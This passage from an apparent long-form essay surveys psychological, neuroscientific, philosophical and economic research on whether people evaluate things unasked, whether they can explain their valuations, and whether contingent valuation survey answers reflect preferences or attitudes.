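All these participants evaluated T-shirts because an experimenter told them to. The experiments show that people can evaluate things, and even enjoy it, when they have no decision to make. That enjoyment gives people a motive to evaluate things unasked, but the experiments don't show anyone doing so.

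### People who evaluate unasked

In 1996 the psychologists Blair Jarvis and Richard Petty published a questionnaire to measure how inclined people are to evaluate. People rate each of its 16 statements from "extremely uncharacteristic" to "extremely characteristic" of themselves. UBC Sauder's *Need to Evaluate Scale (NES)* gives two examples, "I form opinions about everything" and "I prefer to avoid taking extreme positions". Agreeing with the second lowers the score.

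People may misjudge how opinionated they are, so Jarvis and Petty also studied participants' behavior. They asked participants to write down their thoughts about unfamiliar paintings and, in another study, about a typical day, without asking them to evaluate either. High scorers wrote more evaluative thoughts. This comes closer to unprompted evaluation than anything in the T-shirt experiments, although participants may have assumed that a psychologist showing them a painting wanted their opinion of it.

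Another way to find out whether someone had an opinion before being asked is to compare her answer with what she remembers. Suppose she reads a list of things a stranger has done, some kind and some unkind, and is then unexpectedly asked what she thinks of him. If she formed an opinion as she read, she can report it, and it need not match the acts she remembers. If she had no opinion, she has to form one from whatever she can recall. Her answer should then be favourable when she mostly remembers kind acts, and it should take her longer to give.

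In two experiments, people who scored high on the need to evaluate tended to form attitudes spontaneously as they read, while low scorers relied more on memory when asked for their attitudes. So when two people are asked for the same rating, one may report a view she already holds while the other forms a view in response to the question.

Having opinions is also different from wanting to share them. Across seven studies, *Individual differences in three aspects of evaluation* (2021) separates the tendency to have attitudes from the tendency to learn about other people's attitudes and the tendency to express one's own. The three are somewhat correlated but predict different things. Scores on the original questionnaire best predicted whether people held attitudes on social and political issues, while the two newer scales predicted which role people wanted in a group discussion. A website that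 relies on volunteers for its reviews probably gets most of them from people who like to express themselves, and it has no record of viewers who thought a film was good but didn't say so.

### Evaluation without intention

Low scorers may still evaluate things in a quicker and less deliberate way. Psychologists study this with *evaluative priming*, also called affective priming, in which one word changes how fast a person responds to the next. Fazio (2001) surveys this work, much of which follows a procedure that he and his colleagues introduced in 1986. A trial goes like this:

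1. The name of an object, such as "cockroach", appears on a screen for about a fifth of a second. The participant only has to remember it.
2. About a tenth of a second after it disappears, an adjective such as "disgusting" or "appealing" takes its place.
3. The participant presses one key if the adjective means something good and another if it means something bad.
4. Over many trials, the researchers compare her speed when object and adjective match in value with her speed when they clash.

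People usually respond faster when the first word and the adjective are both positive or both negative. "Cockroach" speeds up the response to "disgusting" and slows down the response to "appealing", even though participants aren't asked to evaluate cockroaches. In the 1986 experiments, the effect appeared when the adjective came 0.3 seconds after the start of the first word, but not when it came one second after. A deliberate strategy should work better with more time, so this pattern suggests that participants evaluated the object without meaning to.

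When participants have to sort adjectives into good and bad, they may also sort the word shown before each adjective. A first word like "cockroach" might also prepare them to press the "bad" key. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues therefore asked participants just to read the adjectives aloud, and still found that they responded faster when both words were good or both were bad. Karl Christoph Klauer and Jochen Musch later failed repeatedly to find the effect with this reading task. Adriaan Spruyt and colleagues offered a possible explanation when they found that the effect depends on attention. It appeared when most of the other trials led participants to think about whether things were good or bad, and weakened when those trials drew attention to something else.

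Priming therefore supports the view that people evaluate objects without intending to, but the effect may depend on their being in an evaluating frame of mind. It also provides little evidence about first impressions, such as the viewer's admiration for a film she had just seen. Most participants have disliked cockroaches for years, and the word probably brings back that old attitude. A difference of a few hundredths of a second also may not reveal what a person *takes* to be good, since she might have picked up a negative association with a food or a group of people that she would reject if she thought about it.

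### Appraisal and choice in the brain

Researchers can use brain scans to look for evaluation while a person is doing something else. Maël Lebreton and colleagues (2009) used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a rough guide to brain activity, while people looked at pictures of faces, houses and paintings. Sometimes people rated how pleasant a picture was, and sometimes they estimated the age of what it showed. In several brain areas, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, activity rose with how much the person liked the picture, even when they were estimating an age. The researchers concluded that the brain assigns values automatically.

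Marcus Grueschow and colleagues (2015) compared situations in which people needed a thing's value to make a choice with situations in which its value was irrelevant. The value signal in the medial prefrontal cortex was stronger when value mattered to the choice. The signal in the posterior cingulate cortex, further back in the brain, was similar in both situations, and its strength predicted how much the irrelevant values would capture a person's attention.

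*Dissociable components of the reward circuit are involved in appraisal versus choice* (Shenhav and Karmarkar, 2019) had people both appraise and choose from the same sets of things, which neither of the other experiments did. Participants first rated more than 300 products for how much they would like to have each one. Then, in a scanner, they saw 120 sets of four products. Each set appeared for three seconds before a cue showed whether to rate how much they liked the set as a whole or choose the product they most preferred. After leaving the scanner, they did the other task for each set, so every set had both a rating and a choice. The analysis included 27 people.

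People's liking for a set followed the average value of its four products, and the value of the best one made no significant difference beyond that. This seems to count against the preference reading, because a person who can pick one product has reason to care mainly about the best. A set with one wonderful product and three dull ones is a good set to choose from, even though its average is mediocre. But the preference reading could still explain the result, because the experimenters had told participants that they might receive a product drawn at random from those they had seen, whatever they answered. The expected value of a random draw from a set is the average value of its products.

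The scans showed that liking and choosing involved partly different brain areas. One group of areas, including the pregenual anterior cingulate cortex and the ventral striatum, became more active the more a person liked the set, about equally in both tasks. Another group, including the medial orbitofrontal cortex, also responded to liking but was much more active during choice than during appraisal. When Shenhav and Karmarkar analysed the two prefrontal areas together, activity in the cingulate area varied with liking but not with the task, and the reverse was true of the orbitofrontal area.

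The experiment gives good evidence that participants asked "How good are these?" were not silently picking a favourite. When they were choosing, activity in the first group of areas rose with the gap between the chosen product and the other three, a sign of how clear the choice was. When they were only appraising, activity did not rise with that gap, although some sets had just as obvious a favourite. It rose instead when they gave the highest or lowest rating, which people tend to do when they are sure of their answer. With 27 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a weak signal of hidden choosing.

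The converse result bears on whether people evaluate things without being asked. Activity followed a person's liking for the whole set even when her task was to choose, although nobody had asked her about that liking on those trials. But choosing required her to consider what each product was worth, so she may have appraised the set as a by-product of deciding. She had also looked at the products for three seconds before learning which question she would be asked, so she had to be ready for both.

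Lebreton's and Grueschow's participants likewise spent part of the experiment judging things by value, which may have primed them to evaluate things during the rest of it. The three experiments also differ on where the automatic signal appears. Grueschow and colleagues found it in the posterior cingulate cortex, but when Shenhav and Karmarkar examined that area separately, its activity was not significantly related to liking. The evidence that people evaluate things when they have no decision to make is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so without any prompt.

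### Whether the brain signals are values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, reject a premise of this research. Many neuroscientists believe that some neurons or brain areas encode value, because their activity rises and falls with how much a person or animal seems to value things in a given task. Hayden and Niv propose that there may be no such code. In an early abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *Does economic value reside in the brain?* (2020), they considered the idea that "value is not represented in the brain". In the published version, they deny only that the brain, by default, represents value on a single numerical scale common to all goods and uses it to choose.

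Part of their argument concerns what economists mean by value. An economist can assign utilities to anyone whose choices are orderly enough, but those numbers need not exist in the person's head. When neuroscientists estimate utilities from behaviour and find brain activity that varies with them, the activity may reflect something else that varies with them too, such as attention or arousal. Shenhav and Karmarkar themselves consider a similar possibility. The brain areas that responded to liking also responded to certainty, and both responses might reflect the pleasant feeling people have when they look at good things and when they are sure of their answer.

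Hayden and Niv also argue that choosing doesn't require values. A person can use a rule of thumb, such as taking the cheapest brand she recognises. An animal can learn a *policy*, meaning a tendency to take a certain action in a certain situation, which grows stronger when the action turns out well. A rat that turns left at a junction because turning left has led to food need not represent how good the food is.

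There is evidence, however, that value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex affect choices. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), researchers electrically stimulated this area in monkeys and shifted their choices between drinks in predictable directions. That is hard to explain if the signals are only a by-product of choosing, though Hayden and Niv could question whether the altered signals represented value on a common scale. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, published in the same special issue as Hayden and Niv's paper, keep the notion of value and describe the area as a "value-making neural network".

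Later work with rats suggests that value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex guide learning rather than directly driving choice. Researchers recorded from neurons there and interfered with their activity, using a task that separates learning from choosing. They concluded that the signals provide information about expected reward to a learning process elsewhere in the brain, which adjusts how the rat chooses later. If something similar happens in people, valuations would have a use even when there is nothing to decide. This would also suit defenders of the preference reading, since what a person learns from a film she admired could still affect what she picks next time.

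If Hayden and Niv are right, the scans are poor evidence that people assign values automatically, but the other evidence that people evaluate things without a decision to make is unaffected. A student who says she likes a T-shirt has evaluated it, whether or not any neuron encodes how much she likes it. Their view also makes it harder to work out what the five stars mean from what the viewer watches. If she plays comedies on Friday nights out of a learned habit, her choices need not show how good she thinks comedies are, or even that she has ranked them above documentaries.

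## Must people be able to explain their valuations?

The documentary viewer may have had a good reason for her five stars, even though she could not say what was good about the film when her friend asked. Dewey would have faulted her for being unable to explain, since he thought an enjoyment becomes a value only once someone has examined it.

It is easy to confuse the claims that a valuation has causes, that something justifies it, and that the valuer can say what justifies it. Suppose she liked the film because it let people talk without interruption, and that this is a real merit in a documentary. Then the same feature caused her valuation and justifies it, even if she could never have identified it. But if a pay rise had put her in a good mood, that might have helped cause her five-star rating without being a reason to think the film is good. Her silence shows only that she can't say what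 justifies her rating.

Mulligan (2009), in *On Being Struck By Value*, draws a related distinction between subjective and objective reasons. "Maria avoids Sam because she fears his violent tongue" gives a subjective reason, a state of Maria's mind, while "Maria avoids Sam because he has a violent tongue" gives an objective reason, a fact about Sam. Neither sentence implies that Maria could explain to Sam why she avoids him if he asked.

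### Judging well without a rule

Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) gives the classic defence of judgements that no rule supports. Kant held that a judgement of taste is free of interest, meaning that it doesn't depend on wanting the object to exist. Someone asked whether a palace is beautiful may reply that rulers shouldn't waste their people's labour on such things. Kant thought this reply misses the question, which is whether the palace pleases them when they simply contemplate it.

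Kant also held that a judgement of taste doesn't rest on a concept, so nobody can prove that a poem is beautiful by showing that it obeys the critics' rules. But he didn't think such judgements were private. Someone who finds Canary wine agreeable should say that it is agreeable "to me", while someone who calls a thing beautiful expects everyone to agree. Kant thought this expectation was legitimate because the pleasure comes from a free play of imagination and understanding, faculties that all people have. On this view, a viewer could be right about a film without having a principle to cite.

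Frank Sibley made a more detailed case about words like "graceful", "delicate" and "garish" in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959). We can define "square" by listing conditions, but no list of colours and shapes guarantees that a vase is delicate. A critic may call one vase delicate because of its pale colours and thin, curving lines, but another vase with pale colours and thin lines may be insipid. Sibley allowed that such features can rule a quality out, since a picture entirely in pale pastels can't be garish. He thought a person needs taste, an ability to notice such qualities, to apply the words correctly. A critic's reasons work by getting other people to look again. Sibley was writing about particular qualities, not overall verdicts, so his argument applies to a star rating only to the extent that the rating depends on such qualities.

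Mulligan describes what noticing a value might be like. Being struck by the brutality of someone's behaviour happens at a particular time, and what strikes the person is the brutality itself, not a proposition about it. Mulligan considers the experience a felt kind of knowledge that is neither positive nor negative, unlike the dislike that may follow. He quotes Jane Austen on Miss Crawford, who might feel the charm of Edmund's sincerity "though not equal to discuss [it] with herself".

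Mulligan's evidence that this happens comes from exclamations. "How elegant she is!" doesn't seem to express a desire or any emotion except perhaps surprise, so he suggests that it expresses being struck by her elegance. He acknowledges that the argument assumes values are there for us to find, and reports that Dietrich von Hildebrand, who gave the fullest defence of the idea, seems to have abandoned it later. A person can be struck only by a value that is really there, but a viewer who merely seems to be struck by a film's excellence may feel the same as one who really is, and will award the same five stars.

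### Reasons that apply to like cases

R. M. Hare argued in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that we can't call two pictures exactly alike except that one is good and the other isn't. Anyone who calls a thing good is committed to saying the same of anything like it in the relevant respects. So if the viewer gives five stars to one film about fishermen and two stars to another, we can fairly ask what the difference is, and "one is just better" doesn't seem to be an answer.

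Arnold Isenberg had already questioned whether critics' reasons are general in this way. In *Critical Communication* (1949), he discussed a critic who praises a wavelike outline in El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz*. Nobody thinks that wavelike outlines make paintings better in general. One possible reply draws on Monroe Beardsley, who thought that unity, complexity and intensity always count in a work's favour. The outline might matter because it unifies this painting.

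Even if Hare is right that valuations must be consistent, it doesn't follow that people must be able to explain them. Most English speakers hear that "the red big car" is wrong and would correct the same mistake in other phrases, but few can state the rule. Similarly, the viewer might reliably give high ratings to films with the same merit and recognise that merit if her friend named it. If she could do neither, and her ratings of very similar films varied wildly, we would have reason to doubt that she was judging the films at all.

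Personal taste is harder for Hare's view. A person who loves peanut-butter-cup ice cream doesn't think that people who prefer vanilla have made a mistake. We could say that her judgement covers only cases in which the taster is similar too, but then it commits her to very little. Kant would say that she has called the ice cream agreeable to her, and owes nobody a reason.

Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, argues instead that people can differ without anyone being wrong if each of them can appreciate only part of the value that is there. She is replying to Thomas Nagel, who thought one would have to be "dotty" to locate this kind of value in the things themselves. She compares people's differing appreciation to differences in expertise. A janitor who enters a professor's study sees a banana skin among the waste paper, while a botanist sees rare orchids on the windowsill.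 When Kirwin came to like Rothko's paintings, it seemed to her that they had always had a depth she had been unable to see.

If Kirwin is right, two viewers can give a film different ratings and both be responding to something real, though neither may be able to explain to the other what that is. Her account seems to fit Rothko's paintings better than ice cream, because it is hard to believe that everyone who prefers vanilla is missing something about peanut butter.

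### Feelings as information

A person who judges by how she feels may have no list of merits to report. Pham (2004), in *The Logic of Feeling*, sets out three ways in which a feeling might enter an evaluation:

- *By association.* The pleasantness of the feeling carries over to whatever the person is looking at, without any inference.
- *Through beliefs.* The feeling brings matching thoughts to mind. A customer frustrated by a company decides that it is unreliable, and then judges it on that belief.
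- *As information.* The person asks herself "How do I feel about it?" and treats the answer as evidence. If she feels good, she concludes that she must like the thing.

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed the last of these in 1983. If the film caused the viewer's feeling, the feeling can be a reasonable guide to how good the film is. But people sometimes mistake the source of a feeling. Pham describes experiments in which people who were still physically aroused, for example by a roller-coaster ride, were more attracted to good-looking people of the opposite sex, apparently because they took their arousal as a sign of how attracted they were.

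Schwarz and Clore's best-known result has not held up well. People they telephoned on sunny days reported more satisfaction with their lives than those called on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first drawn attention to the weather. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) later compared weather records with answers from more than a million Americans and found that weather did not reliably affect life satisfaction. People may still use feelings as information, but a passing mood probably distorts some judgements less than the early studies suggested.

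People can also know that they like something without knowing why. *Awareness of implicit attitudes revisited* (2024), a meta-analysis of research on the quick evaluations that psychologists measure indirectly, concludes that people are largely aware of the attitudes behind these evaluations.

### Jams, courses and posters

If people often don't know why they like things, asking them for reasons could change their minds. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested this with 49 students and five strawberry jams, which experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Before rating the jams, one group wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the control group wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for the control group and only 0.11 for the group that gave reasons.

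In the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks question the conclusion usually drawn from this study. Students may have matched their ratings to their reasons because they expected the experimenters to check for consistency. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have relied on whatever was easiest to remember. Five students in an early version explained their reaction to each jam right after tasting it and agreed with the experts more closely, though five people are too few to show much.

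A second experiment used 243 students and nine psychology courses, and treated former students' course ratings as expert opinion. Some participants gave reasons for wanting or not wanting to take each course, and others rated how every piece of information affected their interest. Both groups' choices agreed less with the expert opinion than the control group's did. According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a summary of the paper, the effect was weaker for students who gave reasons, and their ratings did not differ significantly from the control group's.

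Agreement with experts is a questionable test of taste, since a student who prefers the 32nd-ranked jam has not made a mistake. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) therefore tested whether people stayed happy with their own choices. Forty-three women saw five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, mostly of cats. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and chose one to take home as a surprise gift.

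In the control group, 20 of 21 women (95%) took an art poster, compared with 14 of 22 (64%) in the group that gave reasons. When a researcher telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had given reasons were on average about half a standard deviation less satisfied with their posters. The measures of satisfaction included whether they had hung the poster up and how much money they would want for it.

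Wilson and colleagues think that the women found it easy to say something nice about a cat on a rope and hard to say what was good about a Monet. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and then adopted the opinion that their reasons implied. Once the poster was on the wall and they had stopped analysing it, their usual taste returned. Women who had taken fewer art courses seemed to be affected most, as their average ratings on a nine-point scale suggest:

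| Art education | Task | Art posters | Humorous posters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less | Control | 7.39 | 3.63 |
| Less | Gave reasons | 5.56 | 6.08 |
| More | Control | 6.25 | 4.17 |
| More | Gave reasons | 6.50 | 4.97 |

However, the difference between the two levels of education was not statistically significant. The researchers also did not measure what the women thought of the posters before writing, so the idea that an earlier opinion returned is an inference from the control group.

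This design partly answers Newell and Shanks's worry about consistency. The experimenter told the women that nobody would collect their reasons, and threw the sheets away before the women rated anything. They rated anonymously and chose their posters unobserved. They could still have wanted to seem consistent to themselves.

Both the jam and poster results come from small samples and the same group of researchers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A bolder claim, that people choose better when they are distracted from thinking at all, has done poorly in tests. Newell and Shanks describe a Dutch experiment with almost 400 participants in which about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had deliberated. This is evidence against a general advantage of not thinking, but it doesn't show whether putting reasons into words can change a person's taste.

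### Defending a choice one never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Including those who mentioned it in an interview afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26%.

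Most participants explained the choice they hadn't made. Independent judges found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had. A few people instead described the face they had chosen, such as one who praised a woman's smile while looking at a solemn face. Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*. They raise the possibility that people also make up many of their explanations for real choices, since the two kinds of explanation were so hard to tell apart.

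In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010) found something similar with shoppers who tasted jams and smelled teas. Each jar held a different product at each end, so the researchers could switch products by turning it over. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

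Other researchers have repeatedly found that people accept swapped choices, but they disagree about how many fail to notice. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, and the researchers swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time and correctly identified 84% after the researchers explained the trick. Ten participants reported none of the swaps at the time, but later identified nearly seven of the eight on average. Most of these ten had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they knew they hadn't chosen.

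Participants' pupils also widened more after a swap, even one they hadn't reported, which suggests that they were surprised. A second experiment, with 23 people and pictures of faces, gave weaker evidence that people notice swaps without reporting them. Its participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported, and about a third of all their identifications were wrong. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the original study had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were reluctant to say so. It is now harder to accept that the interviews ruled this out in every case.

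People's willingness to speak up also depends on whom they are dealing with. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) staged a computer failure during the task and had an actor fix it either confidently or clumsily. Participants reported 44% of the next swaps after the clumsy repair and 11% after the confident one, though the difference was no longer significant by the last swap. Marchant and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin and others, in which detection rose from 33% to 80% when an interviewer helped people recall how they had made their choice. People may therefore be able to say more about their choices with patient help than when they are suddenly asked why.

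Both interpretations are reasons to doubt people's explanations. Some people sincerely explain choices they never made, and others knowingly invent reasons because they think they are expected to give them.

### Raters who must justify each score

A website or employer might ask raters to explain every score in the hope of learning what they really think. The poster study suggests that explaining could change what they think, though none of these experiments studied people who rate things as a job. The opinion implied by a woman's written reasons correlated 0.93, on average, with her later ratings. In many cases, writing the reasons had probably changed how much she liked a poster, but someone who saw how closely her scores and explanations agreed might conclude that the explanations had revealed why she liked it.

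Ratings predicted which poster a woman took home about equally well in both groups, so checking the scores against an immediate choice would not expose the problem. It appeared only weeks later. A rating that someone has justified could therefore express a genuine preference that doesn't last.

The risk should be greatest when a thing's merits are hard to put into words and the rater knows little about it. Wilson and colleagues expect little risk with can openers, because the reasons that come to mind are probably the real ones. If raters give the score first, their explanation can't change that score, though it may affect the next one. Raters who know they must explain themselves may also pick a score that is easy to defend.

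Sometimes we want giving reasons to change a valuation. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people might do well to examine some reactions, such as racial prejudice, and a judge who must write down the reasons for a sentence may correct an unfair first impression. But someone who wants to know how good a film seemed to a viewer might do better to ask how it made her feel. In earlier studies that Wilson and colleagues cite, people who focused on their feelings without explaining them did not change their attitudes in the same way.

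## Do survey answers about worth report preferences or attitudes?

Economists sometimes ask people for a price instead of a rating or a reason. In a *contingent valuation* survey, researchers describe a public good that isn't sold, such as a clean lake or the survival of a species, and ask people what they would pay for it. They interpret each answer as a preference between the good and the money. If they are right, people can report real preferences by saying what a thing is worth, even when they aren't buying it.

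Economists developed the method partly to measure *passive use value*, what a place is worth to people who will never go there. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, one team estimated lost recreation at about $4 million. Another team, working for the state, used a survey to estimate that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Carson (2012), who helped run the state's study, reports in *Contingent Valuation* that Exxon then settled for about that sum. Exxon had paid for research that concluded the method was unreliable, but a government panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow gave it cautious support in 1993.

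In early surveys, researchers often asked people for the most they would pay. Now they usually describe a programme and its cost to the household, then ask people whether they would vote for it. They vary the cost from person to person and estimate willingness to pay from the share who vote yes at each cost.

### Attitudes in dollars

Kahneman and colleagues argue that these surveys rest on the wrong theory, so better technique won't fix them. On their view, a person who offers $50 to save a species is expressing an attitude. Unlike a preference, an attitude concerns one object at a time, can change with the wording, is often insensitive to quantity and need not predict which of two things a person will choose. Kahneman and colleagues also think dollars are among the least precise measures of an attitude.

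They write an answer to an evaluative question as X = A + S + e. A is the object's emotional value to the person, which affects all her answers about it. S is whatever matters only to the particular question, and e is error. They expect A to explain much more of the difference between objects than S does.

Their best illustration comes from punitive damages, the money a court makes a defendant pay as punishment on top of compensation. Kahneman, Schkade and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote 28 short cases about companies whose products had injured people, and gave ten to each of 899 adults eligible for jury service. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, another rated how severely to punish it, and a third set the damages in dollars. The three groups ranked the cases similarly, with rank correlations of .86 between outrage and punishment, .92 between punishment and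 dollars, and .80 between outrage and dollars. Kahneman and colleagues attribute this agreement to A.

To find S, the researchers changed details of the cases:

| Change to the case | Outrage | Severity of punishment | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is worse | No change | Rises | Rises |
| The company is larger | No change | No change | Rises |

Suppose two companies are equally reckless, but one injures a child badly and the other only slightly. People feel the same outrage at both, so A is the same. The worse injury increases S for both punishment and dollars. If the company that caused it is also very large, S for dollars increases further, because a sum that would ruin a small firm may hardly matter to a big one.

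The dollar awards also varied widely from person to person. Differences between the cases explained 49% of the variation in punishment ratings and 29% in outrage ratings, but only 6% in dollar awards. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to experiments in which people assign numbers to the loudness of tones. If nobody tells them what number to give a standard tone, some use tens and others use thousands, though they roughly agree on the ratios. When the researchers took logarithms of the dollar awards, the share of variation explained by the cases rose to 42%. People therefore largely agreed about which companies were worse, but had no shared sense of how many dollars to award for a given level of outrage.

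The damages study shows that people can express an attitude in dollars, but jurors setting an award are not reporting what they would buy. We need separate evidence to know whether people also express an attitude when asked what they would pay for a clean lake.

### Four questions about 37 issues

In *Determinants of stated willingness to pay for public goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) presented 37 public problems as headlines, each with a one-sentence remedy. One headline was about pollution threatening the peregrine falcon. The participants were 1,441 visitors to the Exploratorium, a museum in San Francisco. Each considered between 9 and 19 problems and answered one kind of question about them: how much they would pay, how strongly they supported the remedy, how much satisfaction they would get from contributing, or how important the problem was.

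The four questions produced much the same ranking of the problems, with correlations of .76 to .87. These correlations were about as high as the measures allowed, since the reliability of each was only .85 to .90. A later study, which used surveys of realistic length, found similar agreement. 190 people evaluated five environmental programmes in dollars and on rating scales, in two sessions two weeks apart, and the rank correlations ranged from .67 to 1.00.

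However, the preference reading also predicts these correlations. Someone who would rather save the falcon than keep $50 will probably call the problem important and support the remedy too. The correlations also describe group averages. Within individuals in the later study, the median correlation between ratings and dollars was .51.

Income might provide a better test, since rich people can give up $50 more easily than poor people. Kahneman and colleagues report that dollar answers usually have little or no correlation with income. Carson replies that people often misreport their income, and that economic theory predicts a weaker link between income and willingness to pay for a public good than between income and ordinary demand. A weak correlation is therefore only modest evidence against the view that the answers express preferences.

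### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Separate groups learned that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88.

Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people picture one exhausted bird, its feathers black with oil, and offer an amount that matches their feeling about it. The picture is much the same however many birds die. They cite similar results for other goods. Residents of four western US states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas there than to protect one. In Britain, people offered 29% more to prevent three times as many road injuries.

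People respond to quantity if something draws their attention to it. In one unpublished study, participants read about several species whose populations had declined by different amounts, and decided how much of a $40 environmental contribution to redirect to each. They gave more when the decline was larger, but a larger decline added about the same amount for an unpopular species as for a popular one. If people had been working out how much good their money would do, a larger decline should have added more for the species they cared about more.

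Richard Carson replies that Desvousges's participants also read what share of the bird population was at risk, which was "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%". He argues that someone who cares about the survival of the species rather than each bird could reasonably see little difference between these. When Michael Hanemann repeated the survey in the same kind of setting with 1% and 10% of the population at risk, people offered significantly more to prevent the larger loss.

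Carson's second reply is that many surveys have found an effect of quantity. In his 1997 review, *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, he found 30 comparisons in which separate groups offered significantly different amounts for larger and smaller goods. In two large surveys, one about pollution off Los Angeles and the other about an Australian conservation zone, people offered nearly twice as much for the larger good. Kahneman and colleagues object to the Los Angeles survey because the smaller programme helped two obscure kinds of fish, while the larger one also helped bald eagles and peregrine falcons. People may have offered more because they liked the eagles, without adding up the benefits.

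It is also hard to say how strongly people should respond to quantity. Economic theory does set one condition, apart from small effects of having less money left:

WTP(A and B) = WTP(A) + WTP(B, given A)

If survey answers report preferences, the amount a person would pay for A and B together should equal what she would pay for A plus what she would pay for B if she already had A. Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, knew of no survey that had passed such a test. In 2015 Desvousges and colleagues found that people's offers for four parts of an environmental programme added up to about three times their offer for the whole.

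John Whitehead reanalysed those data and argued that they passed the test. According to the economics blog post *Shots fired at the end of a debate on contingent valuation* (2025), Desvousges and colleagues replied that he had wrongly treated the sum of several medians as the median of the sum. When they corrected his errors, the data failed under every theoretically valid model he had used. In *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, Whitehead (2024) admits a statistical error but disputes the other charges and blames poor data. One key estimate was $434, with a confidence interval from $234 to $2,062. The original survey, whose questionnaire Desvousges and colleagues had reused, gave an estimate of $279, with an interval from $245 to $328.

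Carson points out that people also fail adding-up tests with goods they know well, as students did in one experiment with coffee and pizza. This is evidence against the claim that only hypothetical questions produce such results. But it gives little support to the view that survey answers report preferences, because the students may not have had orderly preferences about pizza either.

Some economists now set aside the adding-up test and measure *scope elasticity*, the percentage change in willingness to pay divided by the percentage change in quantity. It is 1 if willingness to pay rises in proportion to quantity, and 0 if quantity makes no difference. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked 1,400 Norwegians about preventing oil spills of four sizes around the Lofoten islands. The estimated annual payments were 1,086, 1,418, 1,639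 and 1,869 kroner, from the smallest spill to the largest. Only the difference between the smallest and the largest was statistically significant, with an elasticity of 0.27.

Lopes and Kipperberg consider this within the range other economists have called adequate, but that range is disputed. Burrows and colleagues (2017) suggested thresholds of 0.2 or 0.5 in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods...*, a review for a book that BP funded after its oil spill. Whitehead, who worked for Florida on its case against BP, sees no objective basis for either threshold.

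The elasticity can also mislead because Lopes and Kipperberg measure percentage changes from the midpoint of the two values, so a hundredfold increase in quantity counts as only about twice as large as a tripling. By their formula, the British road-injury result has an elasticity of about 0.25, nearly the same as in Lofoten. Yet the Norwegian figures imply that the largest spill soiled dozens of times as much coastline as the smallest, and people offered 72% more to prevent it. One side treats that as an adequate response, while the other cites the stronger response to road injuries as evidence that people neglect quantity.

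Some recent results seem to fit the preference reading better. Chung (2025) showed people videos or virtual-reality presentations about the Amazon and asked what they would pay to protect 20% or 50% of the rainforest. The elasticity was about 0.58 in both formats, so people offered roughly two-thirds more for two and a half times as much forest. They could have preferences in which each additional hectare matters a little less. But the result also fits the view of Kahneman and colleagues, who expect people to respond to a quantity when it is easy to interpret, because 20% and 50% are easy to recognise as small and large shares.

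Whether a survey passes can even depend on the statistical method. In *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 52 comparisons from earlier studies, nine of them about quantity. With one common method, four of those nine showed a significant difference at the 90% level. Across the methods that could be applied to all 52, the share of significant differences ranged from 35% to 73%. The researchers warn against reading this as a verdict on contingent valuation.

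Carson is right that people don't always neglect quantity. But Kahneman and colleagues claimed only that people would respond to quantity too weakly to pass the adding-up test reliably, and the later evidence doesn't refute that.

### Coral reefs and myeloma

Kahneman and colleagues also asked people about two unrelated problems: damage to Asian coral reefs from fishing with cyanide, and a rise in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, among the elderly. Each participant judged one problem before knowing about the other, then judged the second with both in mind. Half saw the coral reefs first. The ratings below are averages on scales from 0 to 6.

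| Question and participants | Reefs, judged first | Myeloma, judged first | Reefs, judged second | Myeloma, judged second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction from contributing, museum visitors | 3.54 | 2.84 | 3.24 | 4.18 |
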